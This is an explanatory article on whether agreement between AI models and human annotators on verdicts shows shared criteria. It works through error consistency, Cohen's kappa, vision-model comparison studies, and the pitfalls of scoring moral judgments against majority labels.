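# Does agreeing with people on value judgments mean using the same criteria?

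## What agreeing on verdicts can and cannot show

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. It will usually give a verdict when asked whether an act was wrong, whether an excuse was reasonable, or which of two answers to a question is better. Researchers who want to know whether a model's values resemble people's mostly put the same questions to human annotators and count how often the verdicts match. This count can mislead because two judges can reach the same verdict on different grounds and then generalise differently to new cases, as Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*.

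A *case* is one item that both people and models judge, such as a scenario, an image, or a pair of responses. A *verdict* is a judge's answer, and *outcome agreement* is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. A judge's *criterion* is what the verdict depends on, including which considerations the judge uses, how much each one counts, and how much is needed to change the verdict. A *decision rule* is only the mapping from cases to verdicts, however the judge carries it out. When only two verdicts are possible, the *decision boundary* is the dividing line between the cases the judge condemns and those the judge lets pass.

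### Two judges and a hundred acts

Suppose one judge condemns an act whenever it harms someone, and another whenever it breaks a rule. Both judge the same 100 acts. Forty-five of these, such as a burglary, are harmful and against the rules, and 45 are neither. Five break a rule but, we assume, harm nobody, as when a nurse reads a celebrity's medical file out of curiosity and never tells anyone. The other five harm someone but break no rule, as when a party guest mocks a friend's stammer.

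The judges agree on 90% of the acts, but they disagree on all ten that could distinguish their criteria. If someone replaces eight of those ten with burglaries, agreement rises to 98%, though neither judge has changed. In general, if *d* cases out of *n* separate the two criteria, the judges agree on a share of 1 − *d*/*n*, and whoever chose the cases determined *d*, knowingly or not.

In an ordinary collection, *d* will tend to be small. People write many of their rules to prevent harm, so a sample from daily life contains few acts that cause harm without breaking a rule or break a rule without causing harm. Two judges who both condemn harm would also agree on 90% of acts if one of them misread one act in ten. We could tell this pair from the first only by looking at which ten acts they disagree on.

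### Averages and single cases

Comparing averages would be even worse. Each judge in the example condemns exactly 50 acts, so their rates of condemnation are identical. Hearing researchers met this problem decades ago. In a typical experiment, a listener has to detect a faint tone in noise, and the experimenter reports how strong the tone must be for the listener to succeed. In 1964 David Green called this kind of work "molar" psychophysics (psychophysics is the study of how responses depend on physical stimuli). Wright and Saberi (1999), in *Strategies used to detect auditory signals in small sets of random maskers*, explain that it is called molar because the reported figure averages over many unlike trials and obscures what the listener did on any one of them. "Molecular" analysis instead looks at the response to each stimulus.

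Wright and Saberi's own experiment shows that an average can hide how listeners make their judgments. They asked four listeners which of two short intervals contained a 1000-hertz tone, and covered the tone with one of ten fixed masking sounds. Then they sorted the answers by masking sound, an approach that Green had called "quasimolecular". When the tone was weak and the two intervals had different masking sounds, most listeners' answers depended more on the masking sounds than on the tone. They did well when the tone came with the sound they favoured and badly when it came with the other. Averaged over both kinds of trial, their results would have looked like mediocre tone detection.

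The same holds for models of a listener. Davidson, Gilkey and colleagues (2006), in *Binaural detection with narrowband and wideband reproducible noise maskers*, note that a model can match people's average responses and still fail to predict their responses to individual sounds. They therefore tested several models sound by sound, and the best one, a weighted sum of the energy in several frequency bands, predicted up to 90% of the variance in listeners' answers. They still did not conclude that listeners detect tones by energy. In other experiments, where the overall loudness varies at random, a simple energy model, unlike people, picks the louder interval whether or not it contains the tone. So a close match on one set of sounds, even when checked sound by sound, did not carry over to a set where the louder sound was not always the one with the tone.

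### Same output, different procedure

Two judges could agree on every possible case and still reach their verdicts by different steps. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) take up this possibility for vision in *Beyond accuracy*, which compares people with image-recognition networks. They use *strategy* to mean an algorithm, the steps by which a decision maker gets from input to output, and illustrate it with two programs that sort lists. Quicksort picks one item, puts everything smaller on one side of it and everything larger on the other, and repeats this on each side. Mergesort cuts the list into ever smaller pieces and then joins them back together in order. Given the same list, the two always return the same result, so they share a decision rule but use different strategies. A program that shuffles the list will usually return something else, so its output is enough to distinguish it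 from both.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from this that similar output, or similar errors, is necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Two judges who disagree a great deal probably use different strategies, but two who agree may also use different ones. Disagreement is harder to interpret when judges are inconsistent, since a person who answers the same question differently on two days need not have used two strategies. Geirhos and colleagues look at errors because two accurate judges will agree on most images simply by being right. They credit the idea of comparing responses stimulus by stimulus to Green, who also predicted that accuracy would stop being a good way to compare models of perception once the models got better.

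### Five things that "the same criteria" can mean

No one can say whether Quicksort and Mergesort "use the same criteria" without first specifying what that means. For value judgments, the phrase could mean at least five things, and different tests are relevant to each.

Two judges may share a *boundary*, meaning that they would give the same verdict on every possible case, not just the sampled ones. The direct test is to compare their verdicts case by case, but it is a strong test only if it includes cases near the boundary, or cases like the nurse's, where rival criteria lead to opposite verdicts.

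A model and people may use the same *considerations*, meaning that the same features of a case can affect their verdicts at all. The natural test is to change one feature and keep the rest the same, as Haas and colleagues recommend in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where one of them works, gives examples. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie covers for a surprise party, so adding the party should change the verdict, but moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. A simpler test is to ask for a list of considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote scoring guides for the moral analysis of cases. These captured 83–89% of the considerations in guides written by people and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant considerations. This is good evidence that models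 can find what people find relevant, but it doesn't show whether the same considerations affect the models' verdicts when nobody has asked for a list. Many test scenarios can't show this either, because, as *Discerning What Matters* (2025) objects, they highlight the relevant features in advance, which removes much of the need for the model to identify them.

Two judges can share the same considerations but weigh them differently. Suppose one judge scores harm at 2 points and rule-breaking at 1, and condemns any act that scores at least 2. The other scores harm at 3 and rule-breaking at 1, and condemns any act that scores at least 3. As long as every act is either fully harmful or harmless, both judges condemn exactly the harmful ones, and comparing their verdicts cannot reveal the different weights. But if a rule-breaking act does half as much harm as a fully harmful one, it scores 2 with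 the first judge, who condemns it, and 2.5 with the second, who does not.

To estimate weights, a researcher has to vary several features independently across many cases and work out how strongly the verdict depends on each. Oberfeld (2014) did this with rhythms in *An objective measure of auditory stream segregation based on molecular psychophysics*. Listeners judged whether one tone came early or late while small random shifts changed the timing of the others. If a longer gap before the tone made "late" answers more likely, the listener was using that gap. Listeners heard fast and slow sequences as organised in very different ways but were about equally sensitive to the tone's shift in both, so performance alone was a poor guide to how they heard the sequences.

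Researchers can also collect a reason with each verdict and compare the *stated reasons* of people and models. Stated reasons are the easiest of the five to observe but support the fewest further conclusions, because a judge may give a sincere or fluent reason that played no part in the verdict.

The last sense is the *internal process*, which differs between the two sorting programs. No number of matching verdicts can establish that two processes are the same, but other evidence may help. For example, running times can distinguish a simple version of Quicksort from Mergesort, because that version of Quicksort slows down badly on lists that are already in order. With a language model, researchers can also examine or alter the quantities it computes on the way to an answer.

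These senses cannot be ordered so that each implies the next. Two judges who use the same considerations, weights and thresholds, and combine them in the same way, must have the same boundary, but judges can also have the same boundary while using different considerations. Judges who state the same reasons can still differ in their considerations, weights, thresholds or boundary.

### Whether the grounds matter

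One position is that only the verdicts count. If a model gives the verdict that people would give in every case that will ever arise, nobody is worse off because it reached those verdicts differently. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, mostly argue against this position, but they concede the point for what they call simple values, which can include privacy. A system with an explicit list of the personal data it must not disclose can protect people's privacy without understanding what privacy means to anyone. They call this *weak alignment*. They also report a remark by the philosopher Kathinka Evers that humans are very good at interpreting dignity as something that only one ethnic group has, which is a reason not to treat using the same criteria as people as good in itself.

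A political argument supports the same conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks endorse the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are the standard example. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a record of promoting welfare. Gabriel thinks it would be good for parties to share principles for AI in this way. If people don't need to share each other's reasons, it is not obvious why a model should need to share people's reasons.

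The argument covers less than it seems to, though. Gabriel's parties share a principle, which is much more than a run of matching verdicts because it also applies to cases nobody has met yet. Gabriel also warns that agreement may be only verbal. For example, two people may both want AI to be fair, but one may mean fair procedures and the other a fair distribution of gains and losses.

The opposing view is that grounds matter, first of all because they help predict verdicts on new cases. Gabriel gives an argument for this side too. A machine that watches what people do cannot work out exactly what they want, because many different reward functions (numerical scores that an agent tries to maximise) would make the same behaviour optimal. People also reveal their preferences only in situations they actually meet, and rare ones such as emergencies may be morally important. In the toy example,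 both criteria fit the 90 ordinary acts perfectly, and the emergency may well be among the other ten.

Khamassi and colleagues think that such cases call for *strong alignment*, which requires understanding what human values are and being able to reason about agents' intentions and represent what actions cause. In late 2023 and early 2024 they tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. All three correctly explained why Kant held that using a person merely as a means is an affront to dignity. The researchers then described a wealthy family at a picnic whose canopy lacks a pole, so two servants must take turns holding up the corner, and asked how often the two should alternate. ChatGPT and Copilot proposed schedules. Gemini's answers varied between attempts, and in one it rejected the arrangement and mentioned dignity.

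Those systems are far out of date, so the result cannot be applied to current models, and one can dispute whether the picnic is an affront to dignity. The design is still useful, because a test containing only questions that name the value would have shown full agreement.

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their worry about tests of performance as a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. According to UAB Reporter, they expect competence to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, and think the public will need to see how and why a model responds as it does before trusting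 it with decisions such as allocating organ transplants.

Much of this dispute depends on the proviso about every case that will arise, which nobody can check. A finite test covers only the cases in it, and predicting verdicts beyond them is hard without some idea of what the verdicts depend on. So a person who cares only about verdicts still has a practical reason to investigate criteria. The disagreement that remains is over a model whose match with people is somehow guaranteed. Those who care only about verdicts would have no complaint against it, while Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, would deny that it was competent if it were not responding to the relevant reasons. Neither side needs the model to share people's internal process. Those who care only about verdicts would be satisfied if it drew the same boundary as people, at least over the cases that come up, while May's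 side wants it to use the same considerations and give them something like the same weights. Khamassi and colleagues say explicitly that a system could meet their conditions without thinking the way humans do.

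## How error consistency is calculated and what it found in vision

*Error consistency* measures how much more often two judges err on the same cases than their error rates predict. Geirhos and colleagues proposed it in their 2020 study of vision.

Error consistency can only be calculated for tasks with known correct answers. Object recognition is one such task, because whether a picture shows a chair doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers have to adapt the method for moral judgments, which usually have no answers of this kind. Vision is still the best place to learn how the measure behaves, because it has been used most there and the correct answers are rarely disputed.

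### The calculation

Both judges have to answer the same cases, because the calculation pairs their answers case by case. They can answer in different orders as long as the answers can be matched afterwards. With people, it helps to shuffle the order for each person. Otherwise everyone sees the same last few images when tired, and their errors coincide because of fatigue rather than how they recognise things.

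The next step is to score every answer as right or wrong, however many options there were. Suppose a person and a model each name the object in 100 pictures, with this result:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 83 | 7 |
| **Person wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The person and the model are each right on 83 + 7 = 90 of the 100 pictures, so each has an accuracy of 0.90. Their results match on the 83 pictures both got right and the 3 both got wrong, so the *observed overlap* is 0.86.

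Part of that overlap comes simply from both judges being accurate. Call their accuracies p₁ and p₂. If the judges err independently, they are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The *chance overlap* is the sum of the two:

chance overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so nearly all of the observed overlap is what we should expect from any two judges this accurate. *Cohen's kappa* expresses the rest as a share of the room that chance leaves:

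kappa = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

For the table, this gives (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort things into categories, and it is still common in medicine and the social sciences. Geirhos and colleagues added the step of applying it to right/wrong scores.

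To see what different values mean, it helps to keep both accuracies at 90% and move only the errors:

| How the two judges' errors fall | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same ten pictures | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| As in the example | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Independently | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Never on the same picture | 80 | 20 | 0 | −0.11 |

A kappa of 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same cases. A kappa of 0 means that their errors coincide as often as chance predicts. A negative kappa means that they coincide less often than chance predicts, so each judge tends to succeed where the other fails. Two judges this accurate cannot get below −0.11, because they must both be right on most pictures. A kappa of −1 requires each judge to be right on exactly the half of the cases that the other gets wrong.

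Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa values between 0 and 1 for judges of equal accuracy. If the model copied the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the cases and performed independently on the others, kappa would equal the share it copied. The model in the example errs as if it had copied the person's result on 22% of the pictures.

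There is another way to write kappa, which Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, derive. Give each right answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0, and call the person's score on a case *x* and the model's *y*. The expression *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) is 1 when the scores match and 0 when they don't. Multiplied out, it is 1 − *x* − *y* + 2*xy*. Its average over all the cases is the observed overlap:

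observed overlap = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 × (share of cases both got right)

Multiplying out the chance overlap in the same way gives 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2p₁p₂. When we subtract one from the other, most of the terms cancel. What remains is twice the difference between the share of cases that both got right and p₁p₂. That difference is the *covariance* of the two scores, a standard measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Therefore

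kappa = 2 × covariance / (1 − chance overlap)

In the example, both judges are right on 0.83 of the pictures and p₁p₂ is 0.81. The covariance is 0.02, and 2 × 0.02 / 0.18 is again 0.22. This form shows more clearly that kappa measures whether the cases that are hard for one judge are also hard for the other. A judge's accuracy is only an average, so it doesn't show which cases the judge got wrong.

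Scoring answers only as right or wrong loses information. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a model mistakes it for an oven, both are marked wrong, and the case counts towards their overlap. The scores also don't show how close either judge came to choosing the other answer. A related measure, decision variable correlation, is designed to estimate this.

### People and networks in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues took their human data from earlier experiments, in which each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds and the viewer then chose one of 16 everyday categories such as car, dog or chair. The researchers gave the same pictures to sixteen standard convolutional networks, which process an image through many layers of small learned filters. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers combined its 1,000 fine-grained labels into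 the 16 categories, for example by treating every breed of dog as "dog".

Ten people judged three sets of altered pictures. The first had 160 line drawings that a program made by picking out the edges in photographs, the second had 160 black silhouettes, and the third had 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Two other sets of answers came from people who had judged ordinary colour photographs.

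It would have been hard to compare criteria using ordinary photographs alone, because people and networks both got about 96% of them right, which left few errors to compare. Shape and texture also go together in most photographs, so a judge who relies on a cat's outline and one who relies on its fur will both answer "cat". Cue-conflict images separate these two criteria, just as the examples of the nosy nurse and the mocking party guest separate harm from rule-breaking. Geirhos and colleagues cite a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers used artificial bars that resemble little in nature to work out what individual visual cells respond to.

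On the cue-conflict images, kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people. This average, called the *human ceiling*, is the natural standard for judging a model's consistency with people. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a kappa of only 0.068 with people.

CORnet-S is a network whose designers modelled it on the brain and called it the best current model of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. But its kappa with people was 0.066, compared with 0.080 for AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. In all three altered sets, the standard networks were more consistent with one another than people were with each other.

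Geirhos and colleagues inferred that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. They also concluded that CORnet-S behaves like an ordinary ResNet-50, despite its resemblance to the brain on other measures. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was positively related to its kappa with people on silhouettes, unrelated on cue-conflict images and line drawings, and negatively related on ordinary photographs. They had expected that better networks might make more human-like errors.

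The inference is probably right, but 0.068 is weaker evidence for it than it looks. On cue-conflict images, the shape counted as the correct answer, and people gave it about 78% of the time while ResNet-50 gave it 18% of the time. With accuracies this far apart, most of ResNet-50's errors cannot coincide with people's, and the highest possible kappa is about 0.12. The observed 0.068 is more than half of that maximum. The difference in accuracy is stronger evidence, because it shows that people usually went by shape and ResNet-50 mostly did not. The kappa of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S doesn't have this problem because the two models were equally accurate.

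A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether kappa tracks criteria. Some of the networks were trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which makes texture a poor guide to the object. The researchers measured each network's *shape bias*, which is how often it chose the shape when its answer matched either the shape or the texture. Kappa with people was 0.066 for a network with a shape bias of 20.5%, 0.098 at 34.7%, and 0.195 at 81.4%. So the networks whose criterion was closer to people's also made errors more like people's. Part of the rise may only reflect the networks' accuracy getting closer to people's, since a network that goes by shape also scores better when the shape counts as the correct answer.

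### What happened as models became more accurate

A year later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using 52 models, 17 sets of altered images and 85,120 answers collected from 90 people in a laboratory. By then the best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, at least when people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds.

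On five of the sets, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, people were still more accurate than the models. The more accurate models made more human-like errors on these sets, and a model's accuracy predicted its kappa with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, where models had overtaken people, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

CLIP and Noisy Student rank in opposite order on observed overlap and kappa. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with the text that accompanied them, was right on 70.8% of the altered images. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was right on 82.9%, the highest accuracy of all 52 models. It also had the highest observed overlap with people, 0.764 against CLIP's 0.758. But kappa, which corrects for chance overlap, was highest for CLIP, at 0.281. Noisy Student's kappa was 0.169,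 lower than that of many older and much less accurate networks.

The example of 100 pictures shows how greater accuracy can raise or lower kappa. If the model learns to recognise the seven pictures that it alone got wrong, its accuracy rises to 97%, and kappa doubles to 0.44 because the person shares all three of its remaining errors. If it instead learns the three pictures that both got wrong, its accuracy rises to 93%, but kappa falls to −0.09 because it no longer shares any errors with the person. If it learns all ten, kappa is 0, as it is for any perfect judge compared with an imperfect one.

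When a model is less accurate than people, the errors it can correct are mostly ones people don't make, so improvement tends to make it look more human. But a model that is already more accurate than people can often improve only by getting right what they get wrong. It will then almost unavoidably become somewhat less human-like, which doesn't necessarily mean that its criterion has changed.

The 2021 study also suggests that shared training data may partly explain why the networks were so consistent with one another. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were both trained on ImageNet, had a kappa of 0.74. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the repainted version, had a kappa of 0.44. The gap was larger on images repainted in the same way (0.56 against 0.09) but nearly vanished on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67).

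Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to predict the right label in those data. If so, agreement among models is poor evidence that any of them uses the criterion people use, because they may all have learned the same substitute for it.

These results have mostly held up. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data to see how much the scores would vary by chance. The gap between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models were too small to be sure of.

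### Models that outperform people

By 2025 the altered images in these tests had become less unusual for models, because those trained on billions of web images had seen plenty of blurred and noisy pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles cut from other pictures, and another covers the picture with stickers. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

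The best model was right on 67.5% of the images, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. Yet no model's kappa with people was higher than about 0.45, and the range was similar to that of older models in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that models now outperform people by using strategies people don't have, and that better performance has become a sign of being less human-like.

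The sticker images give this some support. At the strongest setting, the stickers hid more than 90% of the object, and some models could still name it, perhaps from bits of background. Across all settings, the best model got 53.4% of the sticker images right, and the best person got 35.7%. A model probably could not do this with only the cues that people rely on.

The kappas are less convincing. Only one person answered for each image, so we can't calculate how consistent people were with one another on this test. A kappa of 0.4 would be poor if people reached 0.8 with each other, but on the cue-conflict images of 2020 people reached only 0.331. Without a human figure for this test, we can say that the models did not become more consistent with people as they became more accurate, but we can't say how far from human-like they are.

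Athreya and Malladi do have a ceiling. They studied how people see separate marks or parts as one whole, which Gestalt psychology calls perceptual grouping. One of their four tasks used 80 silhouettes from the 2020 study and the same ten people's answers. They ran 45 models on it, including 23 commercial systems from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families.

People were right on 71.9% of the silhouettes, and 34 of the 45 models did better. The human ceiling was a kappa of 0.489, and only four of those 34 reached it:

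| | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.825 | 0.319 |

The other 30 models that beat people on accuracy had a median kappa at 78% of the ceiling. They include Claude Sonnet 5 and SigLIP, an image network trained with captions. Across all 45 models, accuracy and kappa were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both).

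The title *More Accurate, Less Human* is a little too strong. In this test, more accurate models were, if anything, slightly more consistent with people, though there are many exceptions. Some are successive versions of the same product. Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6 (accuracy 0.762, kappa 0.471), but less consistent with people. Claude Opus's kappa fell from 0.589 in version 4.6 to 0.329 in version 4.7. The test used only 80 images, so any one of these changes could be partly luck.

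Claude Opus 4.6 was about as consistent with the group of ten people as the group's more typical members were, so its kappa above the ceiling doesn't make it more human than humans. The ceiling is an average over pairs of people, whose kappas ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, whereas Athreya and Malladi compared each model with the combined results of all ten people. When they compared each person with the other nine in the same way, the most typical person scored 0.616.

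We can also check whether Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answers as people or only made mistakes on the same images. Athreya and Malladi counted how often each model gave the ten people's most common answer, whether or not it was correct. Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer on 62 of the 80 silhouettes and the most common human answer on 65, so at least three of those 65 matches must have been wrong answers. This is better evidence of a shared criterion than kappa alone, though it rests on only a handful of cases.

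But the resemblance did not extend to the other tasks. In one, models and people had to pick the odd one out of three objects. Opus 4.6 made the usual human choice 40.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 56.2% of the time, compared with 39% for always picking the object in the same position. The models' rankings agreed only weakly across the four tasks. A model that makes errors like people's when it recognises shapes may still group objects quite differently from them.

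### What people had time to see

Some of the gap between people and models may have little to do with how they decide. In 2023, researchers found that Imagen, a model built to generate pictures, had a kappa of 0.31 with people when classifying the 2021 images, the highest value until then. They suggested that learning to generate images might lead to more human-like vision. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, offered a simpler explanation. The high kappa may come from Imagen shrinking every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail.

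They tested this on a version of CLIP, which does not generate images and had a kappa of 0.28 with people. When they shrank the pictures to the size Imagen uses, its kappa rose to 0.35. When they blurred the pictures instead, it rose to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap between models and people. Too much blur lowered it again. The people in the original experiment had seen sharp pictures, but only for 200 milliseconds, and human vision picks up little fine detail in so short a time. The amount of blur that gave the highest kappa roughly matched this limit.

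The network itself was unchanged. It made more human-like errors because it had lost access to information that people never had. A low kappa can therefore mean that two judges apply different criteria, or that they apply similar criteria to different information. The same ambiguity could arise with written cases, for instance if annotators skim a long scenario and miss a detail that the model uses.

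Viewing conditions also change the human ceiling. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted the 2021 images by how much each distortion had lowered people's accuracy. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than guessing. Consistency between people was much lower on the images at this extreme, as one would expect, since people who are guessing have no reason to fail on the same images. We would therefore learn almost nothing about a model from a low kappa between it and people on those images.

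On images that people could still recognise, none of the models came close to the human ceiling overall, and models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. Xu and colleagues also found that, on mildly distorted images, several models chose the same wrong label as a person nearly as often as another person did. But people were still more consistent with one another than with the models about which images they got wrong.

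The human ceiling varies a lot even when the task stays the same. In *HumanVQA* (2026), people answered questions about pictures under four viewing conditions, two of them brief. One person's kappa with the rest of the group was 0.37 and 0.39 in the brief conditions, and 0.63 and 0.51 in the two that gave people longer to look. The best of 20 models reached about 0.4 with the group's consensus, which would match the human ceiling in the brief conditions but fall well short of it in the others.

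## Scoring value judgments that have no answer key

When two people disagree about whether you may read a friend's diary because you fear she is in danger, it is hard to say which of them has made an error. We therefore have to decide what counts as an error before we can calculate error consistency for moral verdicts.

Researchers usually score value judgments against the *majority label*, the verdict that most human annotators gave. Machidon and colleagues, for example, had three people answer each of their 500 moral questions and used the majority's answer as a "pragmatic comparison point", not as the moral truth. An "error" under this scoring is an answer that differs from the majority's, which may not be a mistake.

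### Using the majority label as the key

When only two verdicts are possible, the observed overlap, which is half of the calculation, doesn't depend on the key. If a person and a model both match the key, they gave the same verdict. The same is true if both depart from it, because only one other verdict is possible. If just one of them departs, their verdicts differ. The observed overlap is therefore outcome agreement, and it would stay the same if we reversed the key or replaced it with coin flips.

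The key does change how accurate each judge appears, and therefore the chance overlap. Here are four possible keys for a person and a model who give the same verdict on 86 of 100 cases:

| Cases on which each judge matches the key | Both match | Both depart | Chance overlap | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 86 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.08 |
| 90 | 83 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 73 | 13 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
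| 50 | 43 | 43 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The row with 90 matches is the example of the 100 pictures again.

*Response kappa* needs no key, because it is Cohen's kappa in its usual form, calculated on the verdicts themselves. If the two judges condemn shares q₁ and q₂ of the cases, then

chance agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

Suppose the 100 pictures had been 100 acts, and the person and the model had each condemned 50 of them. Chance agreement would be 0.5, and response kappa would be (0.86 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.72. Error consistency for the same verdicts would be 0.22 if each judge matched the majority on 90 acts. If the key instead condemned every act, a judge would count as right exactly when it condemned, so error consistency would equal response kappa. This is why 0.72 also appears in the last row of the table.

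The two numbers differ because they use different baselines. Response kappa compares the judges with a pair who each condemn half of the acts at random, and any two judges who can tell clearly wrong acts from harmless ones will agree more often than that. Two judges who each match the majority on 90% of acts, but depart from it independently, would agree on 82% of acts and have a response kappa of 0.64. Most of the 0.72 therefore comes from the person and the model both matching the majority on ordinary cases. Error consistency corrects for this and measures whether they depart from the majority on the same acts.

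The judge who condemns harm and the judge who condemns rule-breaking disagree on all ten acts that separate their criteria, but their response kappa is 0.80. If the key matches both judges on the other 90 acts, their error consistency is between −0.05 and 0 however the key settles those ten, because they never both depart from the key on the same act.

But error consistency can't detect the best possible result for someone who wants the model to judge as most people do. If a person and a model both apply the majority's criterion perfectly, neither ever departs from the majority, so the error-consistency kappa is undefined, while response kappa would be 1.

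Response kappa also depends heavily on the mix of cases. If the person and the model each condemned 90 of the 100 acts and agreed on 86, kappa would fall from 0.72 to 0.22. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether edits to moral cases had changed the intended feature. They agreed 98% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 because one of them always answered yes.

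Comparisons between kappas can go wrong for the same reason. The three strongest models in Machidon and colleagues' study matched the majority on 88–89% of questions, with response kappas of about 0.85. People matched one another on 88%, with a kappa of 0.755. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.22 for the models and 0.51 for people. But two judges who choose between two verdicts at similar rates can't have a chance agreement below about 0.5. The models' lower figure probably comes from pooling five kinds of question with different answer labels, which treats "option A is better" as a possible answer to whether an excuse is reasonable. With the chance agreement used for people, the models' kappas would be about 0.76–0.77, and nearly all of the difference would disappear.

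Error consistency can also vary widely when agreement and response kappa are both high. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language model and six people judged whether AI responses broke a given rule. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, while pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. This is good evidence that the model could apply the rule about as reliably as a person, but it doesn't show whether the model and people gave unusual verdicts on the same responses.

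Majorities can also be narrow. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) had three people make two decisions about each of 100 everyday dilemmas. Pairs of annotators agreed only 65–68% of the time on one of those decisions. When three people split 2–1, two of the three pairs disagree, so about half of the dilemmas must have split that way. On these, the key would have reversed if one person in the majority had voted differently. The same people agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92) about what would benefit the person described, so they were probably not just careless.

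When a model disagrees with the majority, the model isn't necessarily wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, list three possibilities: the model is mistaken, the human label is mistaken, or the text and instructions allow more than one reasonable answer. We can't tell which applies by comparing the model's answers with human labels. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) gives an extreme case in which only one annotator is accurate and so looks like an outlier, as a lone moral reformer would.

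The majority label can still be useful. If a model and a minority of people repeatedly disagree with the majority about the same acts, they may well share a criterion, whoever is right. But we should describe these cases as disagreements rather than mistakes, and be suspicious of an answer key based on 2–1 votes.

### Leaving a person's own vote out of the key

When models are scored against the majority verdict of a panel, the annotators on that panel have an unfair advantage because their own votes count toward the majority. If three annotators decide every case by flipping a coin, each is outvoted only when the other two both disagree with them, which happens a quarter of the time. Each therefore matches the majority 75% of the time, even though the verdicts are random. A model that also flips a coin matches it 50% of the time. The advantage shrinks slowly as the panel grows. An annotator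 matches the majority 69% of the time on a panel of five and 62% on a panel of eleven, while the model stays at 50%.

Machidon and colleagues' results show how much this could distort a real comparison. If all three annotators answered every question, 88.1% agreement between pairs means that about 18% of the questions split 2–1. The average annotator then matched the majority about 94% of the time, but that majority included their own vote. The best model matched it 88.9% of the time, which looks much worse, but the model had no vote. If we instead measure how often each matches a single annotator, the figure is 88% for people and must be between 83% and 90% for the model, depending on whether its departures from the majority fell on the unanimous questions or the split ones.

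The problem is worse for error consistency. On a panel of three with two possible verdicts, two people can't both be outvoted, so they never share an "error". Error consistency between them is therefore always zero or negative, and for the three coin-flippers it is −0.33. The coin-flipping model would score 0 with each of them, so it would seem more consistent with people than people are with one another.

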